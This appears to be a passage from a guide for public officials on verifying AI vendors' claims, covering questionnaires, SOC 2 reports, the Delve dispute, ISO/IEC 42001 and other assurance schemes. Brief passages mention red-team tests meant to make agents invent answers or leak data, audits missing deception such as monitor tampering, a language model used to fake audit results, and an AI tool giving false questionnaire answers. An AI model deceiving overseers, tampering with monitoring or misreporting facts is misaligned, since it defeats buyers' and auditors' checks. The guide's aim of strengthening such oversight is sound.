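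Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this prediction with a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were correct. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

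Officials rarely get that kind of feedback. A school board that approves one AI tool a year may never find out what the vendor would have written in the fields it left blank. A VoxEU column on the research recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence". An official can start by noticing which questions a vendor skipped.

A blank answer doesn't necessarily mean a bad result, however. The senders in the game had no reason to hide good news, but an AI vendor might withhold a good result because it worries about competitors or public records requests. More than half the vendors in the FactSheet study reported no performance results, so an official who rejected all of them would lose most of the market. *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (2024) examines how universities buy educational technology. Staff in that study described a vendor's response to a standard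 security questionnaire as an indicator of risk, but one noted that some vendors don't feel they need to respond. A large vendor may refuse because it doesn't need the customer, in which case its refusal is weak evidence about its security.

If a vendor doesn't answer a question, the official can remove the innocent reasons for silence and ask again. A government lawyer can explain what the public records law lets the office keep confidential, and the official can offer the vendor that protection. The official can also accept "we don't know, because our supplier has not told us" as an answer, since it is at least informative.

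The second request can make a vendor's silence much more informative. In an invented example, 50% of sound vendors and 60% of unsound ones leave the accuracy field blank on a public form. The likelihood ratio is 50 ÷ 60, or about 0.83, so an official who was 50% confident in a vendor should drop only to about 45% on seeing the blank. After a confidential request, 10% of all sound vendors and 40% of all unsound ones are still silent. The ratio for silence both times is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25, so the official's confidence should fall from the original 50% to 20%.

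### Why checklists work better for pilots than for vendors

Some vendor forms consist mainly of boxes to tick. Checklists have a good reputation in aviation and surgery, where they help people remember steps they already want to carry out. Pilots who tick the box for the wing flaps without looking at them put themselves in danger, so the list only has to keep them from forgetting.

A vendor's sales team usually knows whether the company tests its product for bias, but it may prefer not to say. Ticking "yes" makes a contract more likely and avoids the further questions that "no" would bring, and it takes the same effort whether or not it is true. Yes-or-no boxes also leave no room to explain that the vendor has a safeguard on some systems but not others.

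Officials can still use checklists for their own work, such as remembering to ask for a version number. Open questions like the FactSheet's are better for questioning vendors because a vendor can't just answer "yes", but the FactSheet study shows how easily vendors can answer in generalities. Officials learn more by asking for something the vendor would have only if its answer were true.

### Checking the answers

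It helps to ask few questions. Twenty will cover most purchases if the official drops any whose answer could not change the decision. Staff in the university study recommended assessing a tool's risk before deciding how closely to examine it. By that reasoning, software that schedules street sweeping needs fewer questions than software that flags benefit fraud.

For each answer, the official should ask the vendor for a record or demonstration that would exist if the answer were true. The table uses answers from the FactSheet study, plus an invented one about logins.

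| Vendor's answer | Artefact to request | What a nonexpert can look for |
|---|---|---|
| "high accuracy based on internal validation tests" | The test report, with ten of the answers that the system got wrong | The date, the version, the number of cases, and whether the mistakes would matter in this office |
| Bias is managed by "a mandatory human review process" | Records of the last ten reviews, with personal details removed | Whether the reviewers ever changed a result |
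| Data "collected with proprietary methods" | A list of data sources, or the name of the underlying model and its maker's documentation | Whether any of the data comes from a place like this one |
| Policies are "in progress" | The current draft and the name of the person writing it | When somebody last worked on it |
| "Yes, we use multifactor authentication" | A screen share of the login settings | Whether the second step applies to all staff, including those inside the office |

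The best artefacts are those the vendor made for its own use before anybody asked. Forging ten review records takes more work and more nerve than ticking a box, so fewer unsound vendors will be able to produce them, which raises the likelihood ratio. Officials can also borrow a rule from the defence assessors, who gave suppliers no credit for restating a requirement or merely saying they met it. Some vendors will offer a SOC 2 report instead of answers, but it can replace at most the answers about the vendor's controls.

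An official should count the questions a vendor leaves unanswered and report the number. A broken link or an answer to a different question counts as unanswered, and so does "in progress" if no draft arrives. Any school board can understand a finding such as "The vendor had not answered 6 of our 20 questions after one reminder" and compare it across bidders.

A small office may not be able to examine even 20 artefacts properly, but it can examine a few thoroughly by asking for a live demonstration, calling another customer or borrowing a specialist for an afternoon. The official should warn vendors about these checks before they answer, because the fall in defence suppliers' scores in 2022 suggests that a warning alone may make some answers more accurate. Once all the answers have arrived, the official should choose which ones to check at random, with dice or a spreadsheet, so that vendors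 can't prepare for the checks.

The chance of catching a false answer is easy to work out. Suppose a vendor gives 20 answers, 4 of them false, and the official checks 5. The first answer drawn is true with a probability of 16/20. If it is, 15 of the remaining 19 are true, and so on:

chance that all five are true = 16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16 ≈ 0.28

The official therefore has a 72% chance of finding at least one false answer. The next table gives the same calculation for other cases.

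| False answers out of 20 | Check 3 | Check 5 | Check 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 28% | 45% | 76% |
| 4 | 51% | 72% | 96% |
| 8 | 81% | 95% | more than 99% |

An official who checks five random answers on a 20-answer form will usually catch a vendor that has been careless throughout, but will miss a single false answer three times out of four. The official should therefore always check the one or two answers that would do the most harm if false, and choose the rest of the five at random. A single false answer is even harder to find on a longer form. With 200 answers, five random checks have only a 2.5% chance of finding it.

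The table assumes that the checker recognises every false answer they read. If the checker recognises only half of them, the 72% chance of catching at least one of the four false answers by reading five of the 20 falls to about 43%. Borrowing a specialist can therefore help more than having a nonexpert read for longer. A nonexpert who would notice one false answer in ten has a 34% chance of catching at least one after reading all 20, while a specialist who would recognise every false answer has a 72% chance after reading five.

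If one of the five checked answers is false, the simplest estimate is that about 4 of the 20 are, but with a sample this small, the form could easily have 2 false answers or 8. The official should then check the other 15 and ask the vendor how the mistake happened. A vendor that misread the question can usually explain this and correct the answer quickly. Whatever the explanation, the official can write the corrected answers into the contract so the vendor stays responsible for them after the sale.

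## Reading a SOC 2 report

Vendors that don't want to fill in another questionnaire often send a SOC 2 report instead. It is better evidence than a questionnaire in one respect, because an independent accountant has tested some of the vendor's statements about its security. The report is long and repetitive, but a nonexpert can get most of its value by reading a few parts closely and leaving the rest until last.

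### How the examination works

The vendor hires a firm of certified public accountants (CPAs), which must follow the American profession's attestation standards. TXCPA's *Enhancing the Value of SOC Reports During a Pandemic* (2021) lists five kinds of report under these standards, so the number on the cover matters. A SOC 1 report covers controls over financial reporting, so a school board worried about pupils' records needs a SOC 2.

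The vendor's management decides which system the accountant will examine and writes a description of it. Management also signs an assertion, a short statement that the description is accurate and that the controls meet their goals. Those goals come from the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which have five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor decides whether to add the others.

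"Processing integrity" is the category most likely to mislead someone buying AI. It covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately enough to meet the vendor's own objectives. SOC 2 has no criteria written for AI, so an official shouldn't read this category as a test of whether a chatbot's answers are right.

Vendors also choose their own controls. For example, the criteria require a vendor to keep unauthorized people out of its system, but one vendor may do this with physical security keys and another with passwords and a quarterly review of accounts. Two vendors with equally clean reports can therefore have quite different security.

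A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, which can range from three months to a year. For example, one control might be removing departing employees' access. For a Type I report, the accountant checks that the vendor has a procedure that would do this. For a Type II report, the accountant also gets a list of people who left during the period and checks when their access ended. Type II is much better evidence, though a three-month period may not include a control that the vendor operates once a year.

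Accountants usually test a sample of cases. Suppose that 5% of a vendor's software changes skip the required approval, and the accountant draws 25 changes at random from several hundred. The chance that all 25 were approved is about 28% (0.95^25). If 20% of the changes skipped approval, the chance would be only 0.4%. So "no exceptions noted" is good evidence that a control doesn't fail often, but a control that fails occasionally can easily get the same result.

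The accountant then gives one of four opinions. In an unqualified opinion, the accountant concludes that the description is fair and that the controls were suitable and, for Type II, effective in all material respects. In a qualified opinion, the accountant reaches the same conclusion with a stated reservation, which usually begins "except for". An adverse opinion means the accountant found problems too serious and widespread for a reservation to cover. In a disclaimer, the accountant declines to give an opinion, usually because there was too little evidence.

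A vendor can truthfully say that it has a SOC 2 report whatever the auditor's opinion, even an adverse one. The phrase "SOC 2 certified" doesn't show which opinion the auditor gave. SOC 2 has no pass mark, and the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* points out that a SOC 2 report is not a certification.

### What to read first

Some reports, such as the ANS report, open with management's assertion, and others open with the accountant's opinion. An official can find the opinion by looking for the accounting firm's letterhead and signature, then work through the report as follows.

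| Read | Who writes it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The opinion | The accountant | The kind of opinion, the firm's name, Type I or II, the dates and the categories |
| 2. The assertion, and the boundaries of the system | The vendor | The product the office is buying, and any subcontractors left out |
| 3. Controls left to the customer | The vendor | Jobs the office would have to do |
| 4. Tests and results | The vendor lists the controls; the accountant writes the tests and results | The words "exception" and "could not be tested" |
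| 5. Management's responses | The vendor | What went wrong, and whether anybody has checked the repair |
| 6. The rest of the description | The vendor | Anything that doesn't fit what the official knows about the company |

Many vendors sell several products, and the report may cover only the oldest. If the product name in the opinion differs from the name in the tender, the official should ask the vendor to state in writing whether the report covers the product on offer. The official should also check the period the report covers. If it ended nine months ago, the vendor may offer a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since. The vendor's management writes this letter and no accountant tests it, so it is a self-report.

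A vendor can name a subcontractor in its description but leave that company's controls out of the examination, which accountants call the carve-out method. For example, an AI vendor might rent servers from one company and send residents' questions to a model run by another. If the report carves out both, the accountant has not examined either company's controls. This is normal and no sign of bad faith, but the official needs to ask for the subcontractors' own reports.

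"Complementary user entity controls" are the steps a customer must take for the vendor's safeguards to work. A vendor may promise to close an account within an hour of a request, but somebody in the city's personnel office still has to send the request when an employee leaves. Financial and data protection regulators expect customers to carry out these controls, according to Forvis Mazars' *SOC Audit Using Third Party Assurance Together* (2026). An official should put a colleague's name beside each control before the contract starts. A safeguard won't work in this office if nobody can carry out the customer's step, even when the accountant's opinion is favorable.

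### Interpreting an exception

An exception is a case in which the accountant found that a control had not worked as the vendor described. Here is an invented one from a Type II report:

For example, a SOC 2 report might list a control under which the company removes a departing employee's access within one business day. To test it, the auditor took 25 of the 60 employees who left during the period and compared each one's leaving date with the date on which access ended. The auditor noted an exception because 3 of the 25 kept their access for 9, 16 and 41 days after leaving. Management responded that the personnel team had sent the notices of these departures late, and that the company automated the notices in May.

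Three failures in 25 is 12%. If the same rate held for all 60 leavers, about 7 kept their access too long. The sample is small, so the true number could easily be as low as 4 or as high as 12.

This is a serious weakness if the former employees' accounts gave access to the residents' records that this office would be handing over, but it hardly matters if they gave access only to the company's holiday calendar. The official can ask the vendor which systems the three accounts could access and whether anyone logged in to the accounts after the employees left. The vendor should have login records that answer the second question, and it would be worrying if it hadn't kept them.

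Management's response sounds reasonable, but the accountant normally gives no opinion on it. The official could ask for a list of people who have left since May, with names removed and both dates shown, and could see within a minute whether the fix worked. The official can also check next year's report, where the same exception would suggest that nobody at the vendor reads the results.

The accountant may have given an unqualified opinion despite this exception, perhaps because another control reduced the risk. If the company collected each leaver's laptop on their last day, and the system accepted logins only from company laptops, the open accounts were much less dangerous. It takes a security specialist to judge whether the second control makes up for the failure of the first.

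A vendor shouldn't lose a contract just because its report contains exceptions like this one. Exceptions are evidence that the accountant checked the vendor's controls, and they give the official something specific to ask about. Rejecting every vendor with an exception would encourage vendors to hire accountants who never find any.

### The accusations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous article accused a company called Delve of mass-producing SOC 2 reports. Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that helps other companies prepare for audits, and it promised to get them through in days instead of months. By March 2026 it had more than 1,700 customers, according to its *Response to Misleading Claims*.

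*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) is a pseudonymous account by a self-described former customer of Delve who had compared notes with other customers. In late December 2025, someone emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to warn them that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports was public. The group analysed the leaked files, which included 494 SOC 2 reports, mostly drafts. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the reports, and another, which contained a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492.

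The more serious accusation was that some drafts already contained the accountant's tests and conclusions before the customer had supplied a signature, a company description or a network diagram. An accountant cannot honestly reach a conclusion about a system before seeing any evidence about it. DeepDelver also reported that a few drafts contained a finished accountant's report but had keyboard mashing such as "sdf" where the company's name should have been.

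Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type II, and according to DeepDelver all 259 had the same tests and results. In each one, the accountant had been unable to test four controls because the relevant event had not happened. For three of the controls, the events were a security incident, a significant change to the customer's key staff, and the loss of a client. The fourth control was insurance against cyberattacks, but the result printed beside it was about the absence of incidents.

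Delve denied the accusations. It said that it does not issue reports, and that licensed auditors independently test the controls and write the final opinions. It said that the auditors supply the templates, and that similar wording is normal because many companies adopt the same standard list of controls. Customers had also complained about ready-made board minutes, which Delve described as starting points for them to edit.

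In a second, more apologetic reply in April, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free new audits, and halting any automation that touched the auditors' work. But Kaushik also said the evidence pointed to an attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen data and started a smear campaign.

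Delve's explanation accounts for some of what DeepDelver found. If hundreds of small software companies adopt the same controls, their reports will list the same controls, often in the same words. The four identical results are harder to explain this way. One of them is that none of the 259 companies lost a client during its three-month period. If each company had a 99% chance of losing none, the chance that all 259 would lose none is 0.99 to the 259th power, or about 7%. If each had a 95% chance, it is about 2 in a million, even before considering the other three results.

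The strongest point in Delve's favour is that most of the leaked files were drafts. Identical results in a draft would do no harm if the accountants later replaced them with the results of real tests. DeepDelver anticipated this reply, compared some drafts with the final reports that customers had published, and found no differences except a digital signature. DeepDelver wrote that the same was true of every other company in the spreadsheet. That claim comes from an anonymous former customer with a grievance. The accountants' working papers should record who tested what and when, so they would settle the matter regardless of how the files leaked.

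Other companies acted before the allegations were proven. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* reports that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers, including the AI company Lovable, announced that they were moving to rival platforms. These were business decisions, and none of these accounts includes a finding by a court, a regulator or an accountancy board, so an official should treat the case as an unresolved dispute.

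Some of DeepDelver's most useful evidence is about buyers. The author admits that the company adopted minutes of a board meeting that never took place, and that its report recorded a successful test of daily backups the company did not make. Quite a few large customers never opened the report, but stricter ones asked for the latest risk assessment or the results of a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Such requests exposed a problem that the report had hidden. The company had never had a penetration test, and it lost several deals as a result.

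The company also used Delve's AI tool to answer security questionnaires. The tool answered about 70% of the questions, which Kaushik cites as proof that the AI works. But DeepDelver says the tool drew on policies the company had adopted but didn't follow, so dozens of the answers were false.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the reports turn out to be worthless, the companies that relied on them may be legally liable.

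### How accountants check one another

In February 2026, before DeepDelver's article appeared, the AICPA's magazine, the *Journal of Accountancy*, published a warning about this kind of business. In *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, CPAs said that software companies were flooding the market with promises of faster and cheaper reports. According to the article, an accountant's independence is open to question if the accountant agrees to an unrealistic deadline, or if the company that referred the client is promising a favourable result. One of the CPAs said that people should report to the state board of accountancy any firm that ignores the standards. Established accountants have an interest in this warning because they lose work to cheap competitors, but the conflict of interest they describe is real.

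In April the AICPA addressed contracts between accountants and software companies. *SOC engagements*, in the Journal of Accountancy, says that any arrangement can threaten independence if it limits an accountant's freedom to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* advises companies to ask prospective auditors how they handle such conflicts, because the company under audit suffers when its report loses credibility. A government buyer can ask the vendor whether the company that sold it the software also chose its auditor.

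The profession's main check on quality is peer review. Normally every three years, an outside accountant reads a selection of a firm's files, judges whether the firm followed professional standards, and grades it "pass", "pass with deficiencies" or "fail". Reviewers call work that materially breaks the standards "nonconforming", and the firm may then have to change its procedures or let an outsider check its later reports.

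A reviewer who reads a single SOC 2 file can easily miss copying, because a copied report may look complete and sensible by itself. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that one file is often not enough. A reviewer who sees signs of trouble, such as unreasonable timelines, may select several files, often about five, from different partners in the firm. The reviewer then compares them with one another and with the previous year's reports, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* also quotes an AICPA vice president who said that some firms are "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms".

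A reviewer needs at least two copied SOC 2 reports to notice that they match, so checking a single file can never reveal the copying. Suppose a firm copies half of its reports from the same template and the reviewer picks five files at random. Those five will include at least two copies 81% of the time. If the firm copies only a fifth of its reports, the figure drops to 26%, so a firm that cheats occasionally still has a good chance of escaping detection.

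The AICPA also planned to start contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews in June, to help them choose files and reach conclusions. Its specialists recheck some reviewers' work under a programme dating from the mid-2010s.

These measures should help peer reviewers find copied reports, but reviews are three years apart, so a firm could issue hundreds of reports before anybody compares them. The firm also chooses its own reviewer, subject to approval.

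The AICPA's announcements also don't include a failure rate, and the May article doesn't give the number of SOC 2 reports that reviewers have judged nonconforming. A firm's overall grade doesn't provide this information either, because it covers all the firm's work, including audits of company accounts and pension plans. An official therefore has no measured figure for how many unsound vendors could get a clean report, but can ask the accounting firm for its latest peer review report. That report normally lists the special types of work the reviewer selected, including SOC 2 if it was one of them.

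### Warning signs a nonexpert can see

Most signs of a bad report also have innocent explanations. An official should use them to decide what to ask next.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant signed within days of the end of a Type II period | The firm did most of its testing during the period | Ask when the testing took place |
| The price was very low | The company is tiny and has one simple system | Ask how many hours the accountants worked |
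| There are no exceptions | The vendor is careful, or lucky | Count the controls that the accountant could not test |
| A result doesn't match its control | Somebody made a copying mistake | Ask the accounting firm to explain it |
| The results match another vendor's, word for word | The same firm used standard phrases for both | Compare the details, such as sample sizes and dates |
| The firm isn't in the state's licence register | It has changed its name or holds a licence elsewhere | Call the state board |

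The dates are the easiest part to check. A Type II report covering three months takes at least three months to produce, plus time for testing and writing. If a vendor claims it "got SOC 2 in a week", it must be referring to a Type I report or the preparation for an audit, or something is wrong.

Price is harder to check because buyers rarely see the bill. DeepDelver says one of the firms in the affair offered to arrange both a SOC 2 report and an ISO certificate for less than $2,000. At an assumed $150 an hour, $2,000 pays for about 13 hours. Even if the accountants spent all that time on the SOC 2 report, they would have about 16 minutes to test and write up each of 50 controls, which seems too little for thorough testing.

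A report without exceptions is only weak evidence that the accountant is dishonest. Suppose an honest accountant tests 50 controls at a good vendor, and each control has a 2% chance of producing an exception. The report will contain no exceptions 36% of the time. If a dishonest accountant never reports exceptions, a clean report is about three times as likely to come from a dishonest accountant as from an honest one. An official who was 95% confident that the accountant was honest should be about 87% confident after seeing a clean report. That drop justifies asking a few more questions, but it is far too small to justify rejecting the vendor.

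Identical test results are much stronger evidence. SOC 2 reports are confidential, so a single buyer has little to compare, but a state purchasing office may have dozens on file. If its confidentiality agreements allow, the office can compare the test results in two or more reports from the same accounting firm, which is roughly what the AICPA now asks of peer reviewers. Identical lists of controls mean little, as Delve correctly pointed out. But if two reports show that unrelated companies each had exactly 14 new employees and that the accountant tested the same 5 job titles at both, the office should call the accounting firm.

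Some faults are visible in a single report. Anyone can see that a sentence about security incidents doesn't answer a question about insurance. An official can also compare the categories in management's assertion with the categories tested. DeepDelver found one company that claimed its report covered all five categories, although the report only contained tests for security. The description may also conflict with what is commonly known about the vendor, for example if it lists a risk committee, an IT leadership committee and an independent board at a company of six people.

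An official can check the firm's licence in a few minutes. In Texas, for example, accountants may provide attestation services only through a firm licensed by the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy, so an individual accountant's licence isn't enough. The Minnesota Board of Accountancy has an online search for firms and makes its disciplinary orders public. The board warns that different firms can have similar names, so an official should also match the address and licence number. According to DeepDelver, one leaked draft had one firm's name on the cover and another's licence number inside.

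### Frauds that leave no sign

A forger could put a respectable firm's name on an invented report. The licence search would find a real firm in good standing, and the text could be excellent. A phone call to the firm would expose the fraud if the official takes the number from the state board's register, not from the report. The firm may need the vendor's permission to discuss the work, but the vendor can give it in one email, and an honest vendor has no reason to refuse.

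Copied text may also become rarer. An accountant who skips the tests can now ask a language model to write a different description and plausible results for each client, including two or three minor exceptions for realism. Comparing reports would not expose this, and neither would checking the dates if the accountant waited a few weeks before signing. Only someone with access to the accountant's working papers could find out that the tests were skipped.

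Honest accountants can also be deceived. DeepDelver describes a report by a reputable firm that had clearly written its own tests for the client, but had received the same ready-made board minutes as everyone else. DeepDelver assumes the firm was misled. A vendor that forges its evidence more carefully, with realistic names and dates, could get a clean report from a good accountant. Some vendors may also operate their controls properly until the audit period ends and then stop. Officials can catch either kind of vendor with the same random checks that work for questionnaire answers, if they ask for current records and give little notice of which ones.

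## Checking a certificate and the assessor behind it

A SOC 2 report is long enough for a careful reader to catch some of its faults. A certificate is usually a single page with a company's name, the number of a standard, two dates and a sentence about scope. Officials normally see none of the assessor's tests or reasoning, so reading the page closely doesn't help them much. They have to find out who issued the certificate and how hard it was to get.

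### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The best-known AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. A company that follows it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, and audits itself. Senior managers review the results, and the company corrects the faults it finds. The standard also lists controls, some of which the company may leave out if it explains why in a document called the statement of applicability.

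The standard has no minimum score for the AI itself. The maker of a parking chatbot could set a target of 80% correct answers, measure and record 82%, and pass. A rival whose chatbot is right 97% of the time could not get the certificate without records or written responsibilities.

There is little evidence that good management goes with good products. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, call this link a "widely accepted premise" and say that testing it properly would take long studies across several fields. They also describe ISO/IEC 42001 as guidance meant mainly for organisations' internal use. A genuine certificate is therefore some evidence that a vendor manages its AI responsibly, but probably almost no evidence that its chatbot answers correctly.

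The scope sentence deserves the most attention. A vendor might hold a certificate for "development of invoice-processing AI at the Dublin office" while selling a school district a grading tool that a team in Austin built. A certificate can also cover a company's own use of AI, such as sorting job applications, rather than the products it sells.

The certificate's age also matters. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter check each year, and an AI vendor may replace the model inside its product several times in that period. Replacing the model doesn't automatically make the certificate invalid, because the certifier examined how the company manages such changes and never tested the model. The certifier does this by first reading the company's documents, then interviewing staff and looking at a sample of records.

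### Tracing a certificate to its source

ISO, the international standards organisation, writes standards but doesn't certify anybody. Certification bodies do that, and most of them are private companies. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The main ones include ANAB in the United States, UKAS in Britain and NABCB in India. They examine a certifier's rules and the competence of its staff, and they watch some of its audits. In most countries a company can sell certificates without any accreditation, and its certificates may look just as official.

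An official can check each link in this chain without technical knowledge.

| Link | What to check | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The number is ISO/IEC 42001. ISO 9001 is about quality management in general, and ISO/IEC 27001 is about information security | The certificate |
| Accreditation body | It belongs to the international network whose members recognise one another's work | The network's list of members |
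| Certifier | Its accreditation is current and covers ISO/IEC 42001 by name | The accreditation body's directory |
| Certificate | The company's legal name, the sites, the scope and the expiry date match, and nobody has suspended it | The certifier's register, or an email to the address in the accreditation body's directory |
| Controls left out | The company's reasons make sense for this product | The statement of applicability, which the vendor can supply |

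The certifier's accreditation is the easiest of these to get wrong. A firm accredited for many years in information security may start selling AI certificates without being accredited for them. This may be innocent, because the standard for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 appeared only in 2025 and accreditation takes time. The official can ask the certifier whether it has applied, then check the answer with the accreditation body.

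These checks take perhaps half an hour and will expose a forged, expired or irrelevant certificate. They are much less likely to catch a genuine certifier that does lazy work, because an accreditation body sees only a few of a certifier's audits, just as a peer reviewer sees only a few of an accountant's SOC 2 files.

### Schemes that look at the product

AIUC-1 comes closer to what most buyers want to know. It is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The standard comes from the AI Underwriting Company, which also deals in insurance for such agents. Assessors check the vendor's policies and also test the agent, for example by trying to make it invent answers or reveal private data. They repeat the tests at least every quarter, which suits a product that changes often.

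The link with insurance creates an incentive to be strict that few certifiers have, because an insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes loses money if the certificate is too easy to get. But the company also benefits when more vendors sign up. The scheme dates only from 2025. A general test of an agent also does not replace testing it on the office's own questions.

New York City requires a much narrower check of one kind of product. Under its Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer also has to publish a summary of the results. The main figure in it is the impact ratio:

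impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool recommends 100 of 200 male applicants (50%) and 80 of 200 female applicants (40%). The impact ratio for women is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and still comply. A tool that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 for every large group, despite being useless for finding good employees.

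The law also leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them. It covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, so an employer that believes its recruiters make the real decisions doesn't have to publish anything. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or has no such tool. A vendor may also show the same audit to buyers in other cities as general evidence of quality. Those buyers should ask whose applicants' data the auditor used, because it may come from employers quite unlike them.

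In the European Union, a vendor may offer a CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" for high-risk AI systems, a check against rules on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, education and access to public benefits, the vendor does this check itself. An outside assessor (a "notified body") is involved mainly with some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and with products such as medical devices that already need outside approval.

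A CE mark on a grading tool would therefore be a self-report, though more serious than a questionnaire because authorities can penalise a vendor that breaks the rules. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't prove compliance with the Act. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest. An official in Europe should ask the vendor which date applies to the product and which parts of the assessment are finished.

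### Who chooses and pays the assessor

In nearly all of these schemes, as with SOC 2 and FedRAMP, the vendor pays the assessor. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment there. Some plants, chosen at random, no longer selected their own auditors. Instead, they were randomly assigned auditors who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of these plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

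Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants broke the standard for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, but the true figure was 59%, according to Duflo and colleagues.

Those two figures show how little a clean audit report proved. Out of 100 plants, 41 met the standard, but 93 got a report saying they did. Even if all 41 compliant plants were among the 93, the other 52 clean reports went to polluters, which is 88% of the 59 plants breaking the rules. A compliant plant was therefore at most about 1.14 times as likely as a polluter to get a clean report (a likelihood ratio of 100 ÷ 88). Reading one should have raised someone's confidence that the plant met the standard only from 41% to at most 44%.

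The same reasoning gives a limit for any seal of approval. An assessor can do no better than approve every sound applicant, so:

highest justified confidence = share of applicants that are sound ÷ share of applicants that the assessor approves

In Gujarat this is 0.41 ÷ 0.93, or 44% again. An assessor that approves nearly everyone can't add much to a buyer's confidence, however thorough its methods look.

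Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully, and they falsely reported a much smaller share of plants as compliant. The most encouraging result is that plants also reduced their emissions, even though the pollution limits had not changed. The most likely explanation is that plants expected the regulator to see accurate figures and act on them.

An official has to be careful in applying this to AI. The experiment changed several things together, so simply comparing the two groups can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fee rather than the random assignment or the repeat measurements. Chimney dust is also measured in an agreed unit, and a second technician can repeat the measurement. An AI assessor may have no settled measure to report, and can be wrong without wanting to please the client. The regulator was also unusually supportive, and few AI buyers have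 that kind of support. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator was formally involved from the start, approved the changes under study and had people on the research team.

The experiment shows that private assessors can mislead on a large scale when the companies they assess hire them, and that hiring them on different terms can improve their work. Officials can't use it to estimate how many AI certificates are wrong. A single school district can't change how certifiers earn their money, but a state purchasing office, or twenty districts together, could choose one assessor, pay it from a common budget and charge each bidder the same fee. They could also pay someone else to repeat a few of the tests.

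### What the assessor could see

Even an assessor the buyer chose and paid will miss whatever it can't access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Each level specifies how much access the auditor has and what the audit can miss.

| Level | Length | What the assessor can see | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
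|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, which it can test from outside; a limited amount of internal information | Any deliberate concealment; differences between the company's documents and its practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Parts of the system's inner workings, samples of test logs, past incidents, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas it didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
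| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, and any process or decision it wants to examine, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

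The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, AAL-2 as possible by the middle of the year, and the top two levels as not yet feasible. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including the AI Underwriting Company, and would gain from more demand for audits. They are frank about the weaknesses, though, including that auditors at AAL-1 take the company's statements largely at face value.

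A company that sells essay-grading software won't spend $300,000 on an audit, and the levels weren't written for it. An official can still ask the same two questions about a cheaper assessment: what did the assessor have access to, and what could the vendor have hidden? A good assessor puts the answers next to its finding. The paper's sample conclusion for AAL-1 includes the fact that the evaluation took three weeks and that the assessors used only an API, a connection for sending the system requests and reading its replies.

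Brundage and colleagues also describe several ways an accurate audit can miss a risk. The auditor may examine the company's best-known system and overlook a riskier one. The company may loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, without changing the model. Or parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A city could face all of these problems in one purchase if it bought the cheap version of a chatbot based on an audit of the expensive one, then connected it to residents' records that the auditor never considered.

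### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published several reviews of risk reports written by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The reviews show how much an assessor's access and terms can vary, even with the same client in the same year.

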